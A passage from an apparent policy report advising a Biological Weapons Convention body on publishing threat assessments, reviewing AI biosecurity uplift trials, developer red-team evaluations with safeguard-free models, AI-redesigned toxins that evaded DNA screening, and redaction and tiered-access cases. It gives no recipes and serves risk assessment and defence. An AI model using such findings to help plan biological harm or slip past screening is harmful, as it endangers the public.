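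A null result here also provides little evidence about attention hazards, because the organisers assigned every participant an agent and a target. A treaty report's emphasis would mostly influence which agent and target someone chooses, and nobody in this study made that choice.

### Answering questions at a computer

AI made a much bigger difference to technical problem-solving. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 novices for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Between them, the novices worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Some were multiple-choice questions, and others were programming and design tasks that took up to 13 hours. The group with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The comparison group had ordinary internet access.

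With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 to just over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times. The headline result, that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were probably not getting the most out of them.

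AI did not help with one set of problems, a long design task for which the organisers gave every participant the key published paper. The internet group scored 58 per cent and the AI group 53 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had less to contribute because participants only had to read the right source, not find it. The evidence is weak, because the organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But if this explanation is right, a treaty report that cites the key paper on a hazardous technique could give a reader without AI some of the help that a model gives, and its authors should check the reference list as carefully as the text.

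Like a treaty body reporting on biological weapons threats, Zhang and colleagues had to decide whether to publish evidence that could draw attention to a way of doing harm. They acknowledged that showing how AI lowers barriers is an attention hazard, but they published because they thought concealing the evidence would hold back better safeguards. They reported overall scores and left out operational detail.

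### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Good instructions help an attacker only if he can carry them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices were given access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They had no teacher, no protocols and no explanation of the equipment. They had to work out how to complete five tasks, such as growing cells and assembling DNA, that together modelled the production of a harmless virus.

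The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with leading AI models and 76 to a group with only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). The comparison is inconclusive because so few people succeeded. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

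Other measures slightly favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models therefore probably helped beginners a little in the laboratory, and a gain of more than about two and a half times is unlikely.

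The five successes without AI show that a few beginners can turn public text and videos into laboratory results within eight weeks. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. But every participant had a stocked laboratory, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project, so the trial doesn't show that a beginner could do the same at home.

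Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A treaty report contains no demonstrations, so it could give these beginners very little of what they found most helpful.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models in the Active Site trial. It found that bad advice was partly to blame for holding people back, which one reading of the trial attributes to a lack of tacit knowledge. In the DNA task, people first had to choose which materials to combine, a step they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them finished the task. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29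 had used a combination and a method that could work. The success rate at the manual stage could therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, about twice what the original count implied.

The 41 per cent may exaggerate the group's manual skill, because people who made the right choice despite poor advice were perhaps more careful than the rest. Still, if all 60 people who ordered materials had started with a workable plan and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12, which gives a rough idea of how much the advice could matter. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think future trials could find more uplift.

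Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak defence against misuse, because the simplest form needs only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site results support part of this argument, since many beginners quickly learned one such skill. But about 94 per cent of participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with a laboratory provided.

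### Developers' trials in 2026

Anthropic runs its own trials before releasing a model. According to *Section 2*, a summary of its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, participants who used that model in a virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Participants did better with the older Opus than with the newer one, so either progress is uneven or these trials are too small to measure it precisely.

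Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, by having five three-person teams construct catastrophic scenarios with an early version trained to help with any request. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. All five teams chose the same general class of agent. The model may have steered them to it, or they may have found it in the public literature. If models already steer users towards one option, a treaty report that singled out the same option would add little except its authority, but a report that singled out a different one could add a lot.

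The strongest result came from an exercise with a beneficial goal. Six teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using AI, designed a defence for a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams did the work in 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

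Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is plausible, but there were only six teams, and if the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by luck one time in five. Every team had the model, so it is also unclear how big the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

Reviewers of Mythos 5 found it best at mastering the literature and combining findings from different fields. These strengths make the aggregation problem worse for anyone publishing a series of reports. The model was weaker at original ideas and at finding ways around bottlenecks. Its protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them, so someone who can correct the model will probably get more from it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training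 in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The large trials recruited novices or people with very little training, so their results may underestimate the uplift to the most worrying readers.

### How far models have moved on

A laboratory trial takes months to run and analyse, so newer models are usually available by the time results appear. Both the Active Site trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues used models from mid-2025. In the Zhang study, novices with AI scored 28 per cent on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with 22 per cent for experts without it. A year later, Mythos 5 scored 56 per cent on the same test on its own.

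Other developers' models have also improved. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, on three of four biology knowledge tests, this OpenAI model beat every model the biosecurity organisation had tested before. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the model as having "High capability" in biological and chemical risk, and OpenAI (2026) has since released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test tasks are no longer informative about what new models can do. Recent gains are mostly in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk.

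High scores don't guarantee that a model will help people do more in the laboratory, though. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that o3 had already outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Participants in the Active Site trial had access to o3, and most still failed. The reanalysis suggests that a 2026 model might do much better, but only another laboratory trial can establish that.

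The public doesn't always get the version of a model that trial participants used. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its public model of the same class as Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. The company's trials are therefore better evidence of what could happen if safeguards failed than of what an ordinary user can do.

A large uplift in a trial might mean a proportionally smaller increase in the risk of an attack. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift, if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found one, with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is only informed guesswork. In a survey linked to the original trial, experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but about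 5 per cent did.

### Removing biology from a model's training

If public texts help models give dangerous advice, developers could leave those texts out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents about dual-use biology and trained fairly small language models, with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch on the rest. These models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions that stand in for knowledge of biological threats, but about as well on unrelated subjects. They were also slow to learn the missing material when the researchers trained them further on the kind of text that had been removed.

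Filtering reduced the models' knowledge, but they could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt or a search tool retrieved it. The experiment also does not show whether a much larger model could work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

### What this means for a report that models will read

Filtering training data gives a treaty body little protection against hazards in its own reports, because a model with web search could retrieve an official report even if the developer had excluded it. A developer can train a model to refuse certain questions about the report, but the treaty body has no control over that and can't assume every developer will do it.

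A filter might also miss the most hazardous sentences. Filters for dangerous biology detect technical content, but a diplomatic sentence about which bottleneck has eased may contain hardly any technical terms. A filter broad enough to catch such sentences would probably also remove a lot of policy writing, making models less useful to officials trying to understand the threat.

A model can also fill in what a vague report leaves out, for instance by listing the tools in a class that the report only mentions. A committee could check for this before publication by asking a model the same questions with and without giving it the draft. If experts found that the draft made the answers more useful for misuse, the committee could rewrite the passage responsible. The committee should run the model on its own computers, because a company that received the draft could leak it.

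The same check could also show where leaving information out is pointless. If the model produces a general warning without having seen the draft, omitting that warning from the report mostly deprives governments of an authoritative version.

### The question nobody has tested

These trials compared people who had an AI model with people who didn't, and both groups could read any public report they found, so none of the trials measured the effect of a single, general, official threat assessment. The task with the key paper comes closest, but that paper was a technical article, and everyone received it. Claims about how much one of the Advisory Mechanism's reports would help an attacker therefore still rest on judgement.

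Researchers could test this with a harmless topic, such as historical pottery glazes. Participants would choose one of twelve glazes that modern potters find hard to reproduce and write a plan for making it. The literature on these glazes is scattered, making them takes several stages, and success depends partly on manual skill.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as its main term for such trials because the label specifies neither the design nor the quantity being estimated. The organisers should therefore specify both in advance. They could measure how many people choose the glaze that a panel of master potters privately considers most achievable, and how highly the panel rates each plan without knowing who wrote it.

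The panel would also write three versions of an assessment in the style of a treaty report, without any recipes. The plain version would describe all twelve glazes in alphabetical order. The ranked version would contain the same facts and identify the most achievable glaze. The bottleneck version would add the stage at which potters used to fail and the fact that new tools have made it easier. A comparison group would read an equally long history of pottery, so that everyone spent the same time reading. Half of each group would have an AI model, and the other half would have ordinary web search.

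| Possible result | What it would suggest for a treaty body |
|---|---|
| The plain version improves choices or plans compared with the history | Even a list without emphasis gives some uplift |
| Ranking changes choices both with and without AI | Emphasis is hazardous even when models are available |
| Ranking changes choices only without AI | Models already offer a similar ranking, so the report adds little |
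| Naming the bottleneck improves plans only with AI | Models can turn a brief hint into usable detail |
| No version makes much difference | General reports give little uplift, at least on this kind of topic |

This trial would be much easier to run than a laboratory study, because every participant makes a choice, whereas very few complete a long series of experiments. Suppose 10 per cent of people who read the plain version choose the best glaze, and ranking raises this to 25 per cent. About 100 readers of each version, or 400 people in all, would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether AI changes the effect of ranking would take about four times as many people, if that change were as large as the effect itself. The organisers should run a pilot first, since the Active Site trial lost much of its statistical power because far fewer people succeeded than its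 designers expected.

Some participants should be people who have taken a pottery course, because readers with a little training may gain the most. A smaller group could then make the glazes they planned, to test whether better plans lead to better pots. Another group, who don't know that the assessment exists, could use a model that can find the ranked version online. If they also moved towards the recommended glaze, the model would have passed on the committee's emphasis to people who never looked for it.

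Because the topic is harmless, the organisers could publish everything and repeat the trial as models improve. But pottery is an imperfect substitute for biology. Experts may agree more about glazes than about biological threats, and a bad choice matters much less to a potter than to an attacker. The trial also couldn't show whether a report makes anyone want to cause harm, because the organisers would give participants their goal. Evidence about motivation would still need to come from cases like Zawahiri's message.

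## Redaction, tiered access and other partial disclosure in practice

A treaty committee has to decide what to print without waiting for such a trial, but it can publish part of a hazardous finding rather than all or none of it. Scientists have found several ways to do this since 2012, when the plan to share the bird flu details with selected laboratories failed.

| Case | Published | Held back | Who could get the rest |
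|---|---|---|---|
| New botulinum toxin (2013) | The discovery, and a claim that existing treatments did not work | The genetic sequence | Nobody, though vetted laboratories could get the organism |
| AI-generated toxic molecules (2022) | The general idea and the result | The molecules and many technical details | The journal's reviewers saw the details |
| AI-redesigned proteins (2025) | The weakness, the fix and the overall results | The redesigned sequences, the detailed test results and the code | Applicants approved by a committee |

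A fourth group of scientists, who were worried about mirror bacteria, took nearly the opposite approach and published a warning 300 pages long.

### A missing sequence and a mistaken warning

In October 2013, Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported the toxin that Lewis and colleagues discussed. The team had found it in a sample from a sick baby and believed it was the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. According to GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014), Arnon asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to leave out the genetic sequence, and the editors agreed. This was apparently the first time a life-science journal had withheld data for security reasons. Until then, editors had almost always published such papers in full, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*.

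It is still unclear how much the government influenced the decision to withhold the sequence. The journal's editorial, quoted in CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, said that the researchers had consulted several federal agencies and "received approval" to publish without it. The Associated Press reported that Arnon told a newspaper the federal recommendations on the risks were clear. But Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, wrote on behalf of the US health department that officials had not seen the papers, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding anything. Perhaps officials described the danger in conversation and the researchers took this as a recommendation. If so, the researchers, the editors and the government could each think that someone else had made the decision, and nobody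 was clearly responsible for revisiting it.

The journal had planned to withhold the sequence until countermeasures existed, but one already did. In June 2015 a team from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin reported that a recently licensed antitoxin worked against the toxin in mice and in cells. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older military antitoxin, which may have been weaker, though she called this a guess. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, reports that existing antitoxins neutralise this toxin less efficiently than they do others, so the original alarm had some basis.

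By then the sequence was already public. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration had published it in December 2014, after consulting CDC colleagues whose preliminary results suggested that treatment would work. Those results were not published until six months later, so until then anyone relying on the literature could read the sequence of a toxin that appeared to have no treatment. The agencies could have avoided this by publishing the treatment result first.

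Paul Keim, the former NSABB chair, thought the journal had been right to spread the warning without the detail an attacker would need. But he objected that laboratories seeking a treatment could obtain the organism under federal rules for dangerous agents but not its sequence, so scientists had to work it out again. Withholding the sequence from those laboratories gave almost no extra security, since anyone who has the organism can sequence it. Keim wanted researchers to share such data confidentially, either through a third party with no stake in the research or with a deadline for releasing it, so that nobody could use security as an excuse to hold back competitors. The California department replied that it had seen no immediate threat and had chosen to proceed carefully.

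The redaction removed details that a treaty report would never contain. It left in the claim that a dangerous toxin had no treatment, which made headlines and which a treaty report might well repeat. Had the claim been true, it would have been an attention hazard. A committee that receives such a claim should ask whether a second laboratory has tested the treatment and, if none has, describe the claim as unconfirmed.

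### A summary without the molecules

The second case began with a 2021 conference on what new science means for the chemical and biological weapons conventions. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government institute that runs the conference series, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company, to talk about how someone could misuse AI in its field. The company's scientists had never thought about the question. To prepare, they used one of their own drug-design models to generate toxic molecules. Within six hours, it had produced tens of thousands that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

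Fabio Urbina and three co-authors published a short commentary on the dual use of AI in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. One of them, Sean Ekins, later explained in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* how they had decided what to leave out. He wrote that they had been careful from the start not to share too much, and that two of them specialized in dual-use research. The journal and its reviewers then asked them to remove many of the remaining details, even though, by his account, the data and software were widely available. Ekins found it hard to include enough detail to keep the paper from being too vague.

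The researchers' most effective precaution was to stop early. They neither made any of the new molecules nor worked out how to, so their files contained no method to leak. They still had the list of molecules. Ekins reports that people emailed to ask for it and that the company would never share it. A flat refusal is easy to apply and probably right for a small company that cannot check who is asking, but it also denies the list to laboratories working on detection or treatment.

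Critics mostly objected to the alarm, not to any detail in the paper. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) argued that specialists already knew such models could be misused in this way, that a predicted molecule is a long way from a usable weapon, and that publicity could lead to rules that would hamper honest chemists without stopping a capable state. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* also pointed to the many steps between a design and a product, and called the press coverage hyperbolic. Others questioned the value of the result if nobody had made the molecules. Ekins replied that the model had rediscovered known weapons, which he considered enough validation.

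The omissions probably made this argument harder to settle. Outside chemists could not judge how many of the molecules were realistic without seeing them, and newspapers reported the large number anyway. The journal also published the paper early by mistake, so the coverage took the researchers by surprise. A treaty body that publishes a conclusion without its data should state how far the work went. In this case, the paper could safely have included a sentence, hard for a reporter to miss, saying that the results were predictions and that nobody had checked whether the molecules could be made.

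The conference organisers had also created the hazard, by putting the question to people who had never considered it. The Advisory Mechanism's temporary working groups could do the same whenever they invited a company to explain how its technology might be misused. The groups could ask speakers to describe a risk in words, and to run a demonstration only after agreeing who would see the results. But the warning might have attracted much less attention without a demonstration.

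### Warning defenders first

In October 2023, Microsoft scientists Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order matches something dangerous. In a study done entirely on computers, Horvitz and Wittmann found that AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that this software no longer recognised it. The Tech (2025) reports that Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, advised them at the workshop not to distribute their paper.

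Wittmann and his colleagues found that DNA screening software could miss redesigned toxins, and they treated this as a security researcher treats a "zero-day", a software flaw that defenders don't yet know about. They told a few trusted people, including government officials, and gave the redesigned sequences to DNA companies to test. Wittmann told Microsoft that the main screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. The team then extended the test to 72 proteins to check that the fix worked for more than one toxin. In July 2024 they disclosed the weakness and the improved software to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries. Horvitz writes in *The Paraphrase Project* that the updates greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

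Deciding what to publish took a year and a half to nearly two years by Wittmann's estimate, far longer than fixing the problem. Some of the experts the team consulted said that nobody could build defences without the information, while others said never to share it. The team released a cautious preprint in December 2024. When they submitted the paper to *Science*, the reviewers asked for some of the details the team had withheld.

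The team's solution was to give those details to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit whose technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, was one of the paper's authors. They asked of each item whether making it public would add to what someone could already do with public tools, and on that basis put a lot of information back into the version that *Science* published in October 2025. They sorted the rest into three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the software had caught, and the code. Alexanian thought the record made the sequences considerably more useful for causing harm, much as a ranking would.

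A researcher who wants the material gives IBBIS a name, an affiliation and an intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a non-disclosure clause. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the rules also provide for releasing material once the risk has subsided, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. In 2012 there was nobody to run a system like this for the bird flu papers. The scheme partly reflects both of Keim's 2015 proposals, a neutral third party and eventual release.

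Alexanian said the committee assumes that most applicants should get access and looks for reasons to keep someone out. Applicants without a recognised institution can explain why they lack one, and anyone refused receives a list of the reasons and can reply. This is a reasonable default for first-tier data, which she said would make an attacker's life "a bit easier", but it would be too generous for much more dangerous data.

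Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS seems to have published how many people have applied, how many were accepted or where they came from, so it is impossible to tell whether the scheme is busy or unused, or whether it favours scientists from a few rich countries. Publishing these figures each year would make this clear without revealing anything sensitive.

The method also had favourable conditions, since the weakness was in software and the few companies that could fix it were glad to hear about it. The fix will still need maintenance. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, wanted someone to repeat the study every six months because the design tools it used were already two years old.

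### A long public warning about mirror life

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that natural life uses. Scientists fear these bacteria could escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in a short *Science* article, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), and released a 300-page technical report with it.

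Some of them had taken the cautious side in earlier disputes, including Esvelt and Inglesby, who both criticised the publication of the horsepox work. They were presumably still concerned about information hazards. The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* includes a section justifying its own release, which concedes that publication "inevitably draws attention" to a potentially destructive development and that drawing attention is not always the best way to reduce a threat.

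One of the main reasons for warning publicly about mirror bacteria was that well-meaning scientists would probably have created them eventually if nobody had raised the alarm. Making mirror life was a long-standing scientific ambition, so the people who needed the warning were researchers and funders in many countries, including some who had not yet started such work. No confidential briefing could have reached them all, whereas Microsoft's team could reach most of the relevant companies through one consortium.

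It is harder to judge whether the report on mirror bacteria needed to be so long. It assesses their feasibility as well as their risks, and it is difficult to assess feasibility without indicating what remains to be done. But the report argued that scientists should give up a research goal, and few would have done so after reading only a summary. The detail also let critics check the argument for mistakes. Publishing that much detail would be much harder to justify for a weapon that someone could make soon with existing methods.

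The question since then has been which research should follow. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that policymakers who tried to fill every gap in the evidence could bring the threat closer. It published a list of questions it considered safe to study, such as those that would improve preparedness without making mirror life easier to create. This is a form of partial disclosure because it guides researchers without naming the dangerous questions, although an expert could guess some of them from what is missing.

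In *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argued for a government-led strategy for explaining the danger. They recommended transparency, but also careful use of analogies, separate messages for different audiences and preparation for likely misunderstandings. Nobody yet knows whether the original warning deterred more people than it attracted.

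### Private tests and graded data

Some people who test AI models on biology keep their hardest questions private. A difficult practical question with its correct answer can be a data hazard, and published answers can end up in a model's training data, after which a high score means little. When the questions are private, governments see only the score. They can tell that models are improving, but outsiders can't check whether the questions measure anything dangerous or whether the answers marked correct are right. The testers could let a few independent specialists inspect the questions under an agreement like the one IBBIS uses.

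Developers of specialised biology models also hold back data. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, the teams behind two families of models, Evo and ESM, left out material such as the DNA sequences of viruses that infect humans. Their models became much worse at dangerous tasks but kept the abilities the developers wanted. Other developers restrict what people can do with a finished model. Biohub's *Request for Research Access* (2026) is a form for scientists who want to work with restricted keywords or sequences, and approval can take up to 30 days. Biohub reviews these requests itself, so it is not the neutral third party Keim had in mind.

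In February 2026, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* proposed that governments, funders and other organisations restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data that could make AI models more dangerous, and regularly reassess the restrictions. The proposal would grade data from 0 to 4, on the model of laboratory biosafety levels, and restrict an estimated 1 per cent of biological data. The grades are still hypotheses about which data matter most for AI models. Yassif, of NTI, considers it an open question whether controls on data about human pathogens would be enough or would have to cover much more.

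A new outbreak is the obvious difficulty for the proposal. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic, when scientists around the world needed the virus's sequence immediately. A grading scheme would need an emergency exception that someone could invoke within hours, because a 30-day review would be useless.

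A companion proposal, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), recommends matching access to a tool's risk, with criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and ways to verify that users meet them. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes the two proposals as complementary.

Neither grading scheme would do much about the text of a treaty report, because the grades apply to data sets and tools, not to sentences about which bottleneck has eased. The Reporting Committee could still use the grades for its references by refusing to link to anything above a certain level.

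### One finding at three levels

An invented example shows how these methods might work for the BWC. A temporary working group tests 30 companies that supply a certain kind of laboratory material. Nine accept orders they should have questioned, because new software can disguise what the customer is buying. The companies' software provider has written an update, and all nine have installed it. Thousands of other suppliers may not have. The committee could describe this at three levels of detail.

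| Level | What it would say |
|---|---|
| Public | Some suppliers' checks on orders have not kept up with new software. An update is available. States should confirm by 1 June that suppliers in their territory have installed it. The committee has left out technical details. |
| States parties, 60 days earlier | The weakness affects one named class of supplier. Nine of the 30 tested had it, and all nine have fixed it. Regulators can get the update, and help with installing it, from the contact below. |
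| Vetted experts | The test orders, each supplier's results and the code needed to repeat the test. |

The public text requests a specific action, which a ministry can take without knowing how the disguise works. The text does reveal that a weakness exists, and a malicious reader might look for suppliers that are slow to update. That risk seems acceptable once a fix is available. Without a fix, the committee should leave the weakness out of the public text unless the public has to do something about it.

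The second level treats all states parties equally because they all get the same text on the same day, but that text can't stay secret for long. If each of 189 states had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 61 per cent over a year but only 14 per cent over 60 days. The states' version should therefore serve as an early warning, not a permanent secret. A leak in the second month would do limited harm, because most of the text would soon be public and the supplier class can be added once enough companies have updated.

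A state with a covert programme would get the early warning too. To reduce this problem, the committee could follow Microsoft's order of events, telling suppliers first, waiting until the main ones had installed the update, and only then writing to governments. Some delegations would resent hearing after private companies, so the committee would need a rule, agreed in advance, that whoever can fix a weakness hears about it first.

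This timetable has little value if there is nothing to fix. If the finding is that a new tool has removed the main obstacle to some harmful capability, a 60-day head start is too short for governments to develop a vaccine, and all of them would soon know which obstacle had gone. The committee would do better to write one text for everyone that recommends general measures, such as better outbreak detection, and does not mention the obstacle.

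Equal access is a bigger problem for the third level. A committee that gave the test file to experts from 20 countries would be withholding it from the other 169, and the countries given access would probably be those with large biotechnology industries. The committee could make access fairer by applying the same criteria to every nationality, giving written reasons for each refusal, allowing a right to reply and publishing the number of approvals by region. A country with no suitable laboratory could name an expert from a neighbouring country to read the file on its behalf. Even so, some states would argue that Article X entitles them to the file itself.

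Someone would also have to vet the readers, and none of the candidates is ideal.

- The treaty's small secretariat could not check applicants from all over the world.
- If states vetted their own scientists, a government with a weapons programme would simply vouch for the people working in it.
- Members of the Reporting Committee have the expertise, but they might block applicants from rival countries, or appear to.
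- Universities and institutes already know their own researchers. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to biological AI tools, would have them confirm identities and accept responsibility, with monitoring of what users do afterwards. A state laboratory could vouch dishonestly, though, and monitoring works much better for an online tool than for a file that a reader has already downloaded.
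- A nonprofit such as IBBIS has relevant experience and no government to please. But it doesn't answer to the states parties, and some of them may distrust a scheme that an American company has endowed.

The least bad arrangement is probably for the Advisory Mechanism never to hold the third level. The file would stay with whoever did the tests, or with a nonprofit, and the report would mention that it exists and how to apply for access. The Mechanism would then share every document it held with every state party, which is much easier to defend under Article X. The holder could also reduce the number of people who need the file by testing screening software submitted by suppliers in any country and returning a score and an update, without showing them the test orders.

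States might still object that the report relied on evidence their officials had not seen. The Reporting Committee could send a few members from different regions to read the file where it is kept and state in the report whether the file supports the finding. WHO handled the two bird flu papers in much the same way.
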